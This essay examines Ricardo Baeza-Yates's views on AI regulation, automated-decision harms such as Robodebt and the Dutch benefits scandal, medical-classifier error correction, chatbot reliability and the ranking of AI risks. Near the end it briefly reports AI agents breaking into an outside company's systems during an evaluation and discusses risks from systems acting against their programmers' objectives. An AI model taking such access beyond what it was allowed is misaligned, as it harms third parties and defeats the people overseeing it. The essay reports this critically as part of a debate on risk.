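Baeza-Yates has recommended categories himself. The ACM statement proposes "impact tiers", with stricter transparency requirements for systems that have more impact. Its examples are systems that put human life at risk and those used in hiring, housing, credit and the allocation of public resources. Several of these are also on the Act's high-risk list. The FDA, his model for approving AI, sorts medical devices into three classes by risk.

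He made a more damaging point to Zicari, that a company evaluating its own system has a conflict of interest and will lean towards the lowest risk category. The Act limits this by naming the high-risk areas. But a company in one of those areas may in some cases conclude that its system poses no significant risk, document its reasons and avoid most of the duties. Neither more categories nor a continuous scale would solve this problem if the company still measured its own risk, but an outside assessor might.

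### Robodebt and software without AI

He still objects that the Act does not cover systems without AI, which he calls "a big loophole". A company could replace a learned model with fixed rules and harm the same people without having any of the Act's duties.

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a good test of this objection. It began in 2016 as a way to recover overpaid welfare benefits. According to Pursuit's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, the program took people's annual income figures from the tax office, spread them evenly over the year, and compared them with the benefits people received each fortnight.

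Suppose a casual worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half. Her income for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The program therefore counts A$1,000 of income in each fortnight on benefits, when she earned nothing, and she receives a debt notice even though she reported everything correctly.

The Star's *Australian Robodebt scandal shows the risk of rule by algorithm* (2022) reports that 400,000 people had wrongly calculated overpayments. One of them, the musician Nathan Kearney, could not reach a human in government to correct the error, and his case lasted five years.

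The Robodebt scheme used no AI, as Anton van den Hengel, the director of an Australian AI research centre, stresses in GovTech Review's *AI not to blame for Robodebt failures*. In his view, people made a bad decision and automation applied it at scale. The EU AI Act would not apply if a European agency ran the same program, because the Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and officials wrote Robodebt's formula in full.

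Robodebt therefore supports Baeza-Yates on the narrow point that a law limited to AI misses some of the worst automated decisions. Some Australians have drawn the same lesson. Human Technology Institute's *HTI submission Use of ADM by Government* (2025) urged the government to keep its rules for automated decisions technology-neutral. Chaney (2026), an independent member of parliament, wrote that the same rules should apply to simple automation and to AI. By then, more than a year after its consultation ended, the government still had no framework.

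Alongside the AI Act, the European Union has the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018. Its Article 22 does not mention AI, but it gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under the first two, people can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must itself contain suitable safeguards. The GDPR also requires an impact assessment before an organisation makes such decisions systematically. Baeza-Yates's Vienna slides quote Article 22 at length and list what it requires of organisations.

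A European Robodebt would thus have faced legal obstacles, and someone in Kearney's position would have had grounds to demand human intervention. The word "solely" weakens this protection, because an agency might argue that an official who approves each notice makes the decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The loophole is therefore smaller than Baeza-Yates suggests, but software without AI still escapes the Act's more detailed duties, such as testing for accuracy and keeping logs.

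Robodebt was also illegal under Australian law at the time, so a lack of laws does not explain why it went on for years. The relevant questions under the legitimacy principle are whether the agency had the authority to raise these debts and whether annual income could show what someone earned in a given fortnight. The answer to both was no, and officials could have found this out before they sent the first notice. But the institution that would have had to check was the one that wanted the money, so the case is a better argument for outside approval than for a wider definition of AI.

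### Advice to Chile

In 2025 Graells-Garrido asked Baeza-Yates what he would tell Chile's president about an AI strategy for the state. Baeza-Yates advised against copying the European law. He recommended regulating by area, such as health or education, independently of the technology, and covering all software, since any program can harm people or the environment. He also suggested that the government adopt responsible AI in its own work before regulating each economic sector. He said that Chile had once been an experiment in economic policy without democratic consent, and that it could now choose democratically to be the example for responsible AI.

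By contrast, the bill before Chile's Congress, first introduced in 2023, is inspired by the EU law and has four levels of risk, according to the Senate's description in CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas*: unacceptable, high, limited and no evident risk. It would ban social scoring, for example, and create an authority to audit high-risk systems and impose fines.

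The government of José Antonio Kast wants to replace this text. In August 2026 his science minister, Ximena Lincolao, called the bill incongruous and pointed to the United States and Singapore as better models (T13, *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley*, 2026). *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno en la ley* (Corvalán, 2026) reports experts' warnings that the government would have to cut bureaucracy without leaving rights unprotected. The Senate's science and technology committee waited for the new text, and when it did not arrive, voted unanimously in November to approve the existing bill in general.

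The government filed its replacement for the AI bill on 4 December 2026. *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA* (Olmos and Rivera, 2026) describes a framework law that would let people develop and use AI without prior authorisation. The law would concentrate on the state's own use of AI and leave penalties to general and sector-specific laws. Congress has yet to decide between the two approaches.

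The replacement follows some of Baeza-Yates's advice. It abandons the European model, gives sectoral law a larger role and focuses particularly on the state. But it still covers only AI rather than all software, and the freedom to proceed without authorisation conflicts with his proposal that an office review the riskier systems before release. A government can accept his criticism of how the EU decides which systems need strict control without adopting the controls he wanted instead.

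## Irresponsible AI, the limits of models and the dispute over AI risk

Baeza-Yates uses the term "irresponsible AI" for the harms that institutions should answer for. The fault may be in the data, the model or the people who decided to use it. In his July 2026 slides, he lists ten kinds, including automated discrimination, pseudoscience, human incompetence, disinformation and damage to mental health.

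### Discrimination, pseudoscience and incompetence

His main example of discrimination is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From 2013 the tax authority used software to flag claims that looked fraudulent. Baeza-Yates told data.world that about 26,000 families, many of them immigrants, were falsely accused and had to repay as much as five years of benefits. Some lost their homes, and in January 2021 the government resigned.

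The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the risk model had considered whether a parent held Dutch citizenship. The software only selected families for scrutiny, but officials then applied an all-or-nothing rule that could make a family lose the whole benefit over a small gap in the paperwork. A fairer model would have spread the harm more evenly but left that rule in place.

Baeza-Yates also seems to conflate two affairs. The February 2020 ruling he cites concerned SyRI, a separate Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, and came from a district court in The Hague, not the Supreme Court.

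Baeza-Yates's first example of pseudoscience is Cesare Lombroso, a nineteenth-century doctor in Turin who collected hundreds of skulls but never proved that criminals' skulls were different. Researchers have since trained models to infer criminality, sexual orientation or political views from photographs of faces. Baeza-Yates says these models pick up beards, hairstyles and hats. Aichinger-Fankhauser (2023), in *Don't Humanize AI!*, quotes him as saying that the algorithms are "merely re-discovering stereotypes, not doing science".

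Baeza-Yates criticises studies by the Stanford psychologist Michal Kosinski, who has presented them as a warning about privacy. That is a fair reply, because a guess based on someone's beard can still reveal something private about them. But it doesn't justify using such tools on individuals. Baeza-Yates puts their accuracy at about 70%. Suppose a program is right about 70% of the people who have a trait and 70% of those who don't. If it screens 1,000 people, 50 of whom have the trait, it flags 35 of the 50 and 285 of the other 950, so 89% of the people it flags don't have the trait.

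Human incompetence covers systems that people built or tested badly. In 2021, for example, Facebook took down the page of the French town of Bitche. Baeza-Yates blames an engineer who used a hate-speech filter trained on English, and says the town needed three weeks to get its page back.

A more serious example is COMPAS, the US criminal-risk system. Baeza-Yates's slides say that COMPAS uses 137 features and is 65% accurate, plus or minus 1, while a simple formula with two features is 67% accurate, plus or minus 2. Because the ranges overlap, the comparison shows only that COMPAS had no measurable advantage in accuracy, not that the simple formula is better. The maker of COMPAS replied that its risk score uses just six inputs. If so, the difference in complexity is smaller, but the company still has to explain what courts gain by paying for the system.

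The slides also warn of leakage, which occurs when a model's training or test data contain information that the model would not have in real use. A model that predicts pneumonia will look excellent if its inputs include the antibiotics that doctors prescribed after the diagnosis.

### What an average hides

Even a well-run test can mislead if its only result is an average. Suppose a model is right on every easy case and on half of the hard ones, and there are two easy cases for each hard one. Its accuracy is (100 + 100 + 50) / 3, or about 83%. But a hospital that consults the model only about hard cases will get the right answer half the time.

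Baeza-Yates therefore wants developers to measure how hard each case is. In one experiment, he and his doctoral student Abolfazl Mohammadi-Seif trained models to count between 1 and 18 faces in a picture. Errors rose as the pictures became more crowded, and models trained on simple pictures failed on crowded ones.

An average also counts all errors equally. Baeza-Yates has worked on a game that screens children for dyslexia, which affects about 10% of people to some degree. Missing a dyslexic child does much more harm than sending a child without dyslexia to a specialist. The slides give the game's accuracy as 81% in Spanish and 90% in English, but a program that classified every child as not dyslexic would also be right about 90% of the time. Parents need to know how many dyslexic children the game misses, which accuracy alone doesn't show.

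### Non-human errors

In 2022 Baeza-Yates and Marina Estévez-Almenzar introduced the term "non-human error" for a mistake by a model that a person would not make, such as calling a dog a cat. Confusing a husky with a malamute does not count, because people make that kind of mistake too. The two researchers examined a model that sorted pictures of pets into 37 breeds, 25 of dogs and 12 of cats. The model was right 93% of the time, and they classed eight of its 241 errors as non-human.

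The share of non-human errors depends heavily on the test. In *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026) tested a pet classifier on 18,500 pictures from the Web. The classifier made 4,280 errors, and in 1,843 of them (43%) it confused cats with dogs.

People and machines also make different mistakes when recognising faces. *A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition* (Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo, 2025) compared two automated systems with human annotators. Poor lighting and awkward angles misled the annotators, while the systems more often mistook two different people for the same person. This supports using people and machines together, since each can catch some of the other's mistakes.

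The concept of a "non-human" error is less clear outside pets. In their error-correction paper, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates extend it to any confusion of a malignant skin lesion with a benign one, although doctors make that mistake too. They admit this and say they are targeting harmful errors. "Critical error" is then the better name, because the severity of a mistake is separate from whether a person would make it. Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025) also note in a workshop paper that "human error" suggests a uniformity that hardly exists in real life.

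### Reducing critical errors

The error-correction method keeps the original classifier unchanged and adds two small models that take its output probabilities as input. The first estimates whether the answer is wrong. If it probably is, the second estimates whether the mistake confuses two groups of classes that are important to separate, such as benign and malignant. If so, the program switches to the most probable class in the other group. This adds less than 2% to the running time.

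The method reduced critical errors by 7.7% on images of pets, 12.6% on prostate tissue and 34.1% on skin lesions. The skin figure is the most misleading, because false alarms fell from 153 to 75 but missed cancers, the most dangerous error, rose slightly from 67 to 70. On prostate tissue, missed cancers fell from 136 to 115.

A simpler remedy, training a model only to tell benign from malignant skin lesions, would also have achieved most of the gain. The original model made this distinction correctly for 85.5% of lesions and the corrected model for 90.4%, while the model trained only on that distinction reached 89.4%.

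Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *Risk-Calibrated Learning*, deal with missed cancers directly. They change the training itself, by multiplying the usual penalty for an error, $L_{CE}$, by a weight that depends on the true class $y$ and the predicted class $\hat{y}$:

$$L_{RC}(x,y)=M_{y,\hat{y}}\cdot L_{CE}(x,y)$$

The weight is 1 for a confusion between two benign or two malignant types, 5 for a false alarm and 20 for a missed cancer. They compared the method with Focal Loss, a common way of training that concentrates on difficult examples, using two kinds of neural network on four sets of medical images. Some of the results:

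| Images | Network | Critical cases missed, Focal Loss | Critical cases missed, new method | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | ResNet-50 | 39.4% | 18.2% | 80.9% to 76.1% |
| Prostate tissue | ViT-B16 | 10.7% | 0.8% | 71.1% to 57.8% |
| Breast tissue | ResNet-50 | 3.0% | 2.4% | 53.8% to 56.0% |
| Brain scans | ResNet-50 | 0% | 0% | 99.5% to 99.3% |

The paper reports relative reductions in critical errors of 20.0% to 92.4%. The largest is for prostate tissue, where the network lost 13 points of accuracy. The smallest, for breast tissue, is a fall of only 0.6 percentage points, and one of the brain-scan networks had no critical errors to remove. Focal Loss is a weak baseline for skin. Ordinary weighting by class rarity reduces missed cases to 25.7%, so the paper's method improves on it by 29%, compared with 54% over Focal Loss.

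The result for skin is still valuable. The ResNet-50 network missed 56 cancers instead of 121, but raised 252 false alarms instead of 176. Most patients would accept 76 more false alarms to find 65 more cancers. But with the weight for missed cancers kept at 20 and the weight for false alarms cut to 1, the network missed under 4% of cancers by calling most lesions malignant. Somebody has to choose these weights, which is a medical and ethical decision. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates recommend the method for sorting cases that an expert will check, not for diagnosis without a doctor.

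### Predicting an answer and retrieving one

A chatbot can be wrong in far more ways than a classifier that chooses among seven skin conditions. Baeza-Yates experienced this in February 2023, when a Brazilian LinkedIn user asked ChatGPT for leading Brazilian AI researchers who had died in the previous two decades. The answer included Baeza-Yates and claimed that he had worked for a long time at the University of São Paulo and died in 2021. A later version correctly described him as alive but got seven facts wrong in his biography.

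In *¿Podemos contener a la inteligencia artificial generativa?*, Baeza-Yates gives a second example of why a model that predicts answers is no substitute for a search engine. He asked ChatGPT in Spanish and in English which European capital is the highest, and got different answers. He argues that a serious search engine should give the same answer in every language, because otherwise people will hold contradictory beliefs based on the same chatbot.

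A chatbot should give the same answer in every language when asked the height of a city, but for some questions doing so is a problem. In an interview with Martínez and Gutiérrez, Baeza-Yates gave as his favourite example of cultural colonisation a chatbot that says there are seven continents, as people in the United States learn, when many Latin Americans learn to count America as one continent.

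Emily Bender's argument for preferring a search engine that is wrong half the time to one that is wrong 1% of the time depends on how many errors suspicious users catch. Over 100 questions, they have to catch 49 of the worse engine's 50 errors to end up with one false belief, the same number as people who believe everything the better engine returns. If they catch 90% of the errors, they are left with five false beliefs.

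Baeza-Yates told Graells-Garrido that very few experts know the right answer to a difficult question. This explains why nobody notices the 1%, but it also weakens the argument, since people who cannot recognise such an error would miss it from either engine.

The worse engine does less harm only if people use it far less. If the better engine answers a million health questions, it gives 10,000 wrong answers. If people distrust the worse one so much that they ask it only 10,000 questions, it gives 5,000 wrong answers. Bender's point is therefore a sound warning about trust growing faster than accuracy, but it doesn't help much in deciding which engine a person should use.

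### Humanising language and the claim that models do not reason

Baeza-Yates thinks the words people use for chatbots encourage this trust. His 2026 slides say that models don't read, write, think or lie, and that they "don't hallucinate; they make mistakes". In 2023 he proposed "fake statement" instead of "hallucination", because "hallucination" suggests no harm to other people. He told an audience at the Complexity Science Hub that he liked "machine usefulness", the sociologist Helga Nowotny's suggested name for AI, and suggested "collaborative machines" as an alternative.

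He admits the habit is hard to avoid. In the same slides, he describes chatbots as naive and drugged, though under the heading "pseudo-personality".

The habit can have serious consequences when a lonely or ill person treats a chatbot as a companion. Baeza-Yates often cites a Belgian man who killed himself in 2023 after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot. In his slides, he now counts 18 suicides and seven murders. The count cannot show how many of the deaths would have happened anyway, but it is reason enough for companies to test how their products respond to people in distress.

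The slides also say that models "don't reason, but they b.s. convincingly". Four months later, in November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP. Whether VP equals VNP is an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem and had been open since the late 1970s. The result means, roughly, that no short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute a quantity called the permanent for large tables of numbers. Each proof comes with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed both proofs on his blog that month.

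Lean checks whether each step of a proof is valid, and fluent prose cannot affect the result, so "b.s." is the wrong description of these proofs. They cannot have leaked from the training data, because no one had proved these results before. A system also could not have found them by trying random steps until Lean accepted a proof, because there are far too many possible steps. If reasoning means finding a chain of valid steps to a new conclusion, AI systems can reason.

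If reasoning also requires understanding what the steps mean, the proofs don't establish whether these systems reason. A correct proof is evidence of ability but not of understanding, and philosophers disagree about what understanding is. Baeza-Yates may be right about understanding and still be wrong about what these systems can do. Ability and reliability matter more than understanding to someone deciding whether to use a system.

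Baeza-Yates's warning about reliability has held up better than his claim about reasoning. A system that proves a famous theorem may still invent a biography. Mathematicians can check a proof with software, but no such checker exists for most medical or legal advice.

### The bubble, work and lost skills

In 2025, Baeza-Yates said that AI was both a bubble and a lasting change, like the internet before 2000, and that nobody yet knew which parts would last. This view is sensible but hard to prove wrong, since almost any outcome would fit it.

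Baeza-Yates describes a utopia for work but declines to make a prediction. In this utopia, AI would do all the jobs people dislike, everyone would receive a universal wage, and people could become the writers, musicians or dancers they wanted to be. The wage is the difficult part. Without it, people who lose an unpleasant job also lose their income, and Baeza-Yates told Zicari that with AI today "rich people reap the benefits while poor people suffer the result".

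He also fears that people could lose their reading and writing skills, just as those who rely on GPS forget how to find their way. He advises doctoral students not to generate text with chatbots, even if the result is almost as good as their own, because laziness produces mediocrity. The comparison with GPS is imperfect, because most people gave up map-reading willingly and lost little, whereas many people work out what they think by writing.

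### Which risks come first

Baeza-Yates ranks the risks of AI by how often they occur and how many people they affect, on a scale of up to five billion people. His chart includes mental health, disinformation, discrimination, the labour market and artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He told Martínez and Gutiérrez that, leaving discrimination aside, mental health and disinformation were perhaps the two most important harms.

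Scale is the best argument for starting with frequent harms. A chatbot with five billion users that seriously harmed only 0.001% of them would harm 50,000 people. These harms are also happening now, so researchers can study them and courts can hear the victims. Baeza-Yates cites an OECD monitor that has recorded more than 16,000 incidents and adds over 600 a month, and he believes most incidents never become public.

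Baeza-Yates has been sceptical of AGI for years. *Rights, trust and ethical choice with Ricardo Baeza-Yates* (Byford and Baeza-Yates, 2022), a podcast, covers why people want to create it at all, among other topics. In March 2023 an open letter called for AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Baeza-Yates wrote that the request was based on exaggerated future dangers from AGI and had ethical problems, but that it had usefully drawn the public's attention. He was only partly fair to the letter, which also raised two concerns on his own list, that machines could flood people with propaganda and automate away all jobs.

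In May 2023, more than 350 researchers, executives and others, including Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, then signed a one-sentence statement calling for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be made a global priority (Goudarzi, 2023). Baeza-Yates does not seem to have responded to it directly. His nearest remark came a few weeks earlier, when he approvingly quoted the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, who feared that AI would drive people insane rather than destroy them.

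The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who signed the March letter, argued that disinformation and other near-term risks are easy to predict, while the harm from systems that act against their programmers' objectives is not. He wanted researchers to study both. Ranking risks by frequency works badly for the second kind. If frequency means past incidents, a catastrophe that has never happened scores zero until it happens. If it means probability, someone has to estimate it, and even an unlikely catastrophe can outweigh many frequent harms, since a 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

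The weakness of this argument is that its conclusion depends almost entirely on a figure nobody knows, which could be 1% or a millionth of that. But the danger is no longer purely speculative. In August 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, described how AI agents had broken into an outside company's systems during a test. This was far from a catastrophe, and Baeza-Yates could reasonably call it irresponsible AI, since people had set up the test and failed to contain it. He writes in his slides that models "have no intentions, but they can cause harm", and a break-in causes damage whether or not the agents intended it.

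Holding the institution responsible afterwards works when a court can order compensation, but not when the harm leaves no one to compensate. For that kind of risk, Baeza-Yates's proposal that an outside office review dangerous systems before release is more useful than his ranking, because the office could refuse permission before there were any incidents to count.
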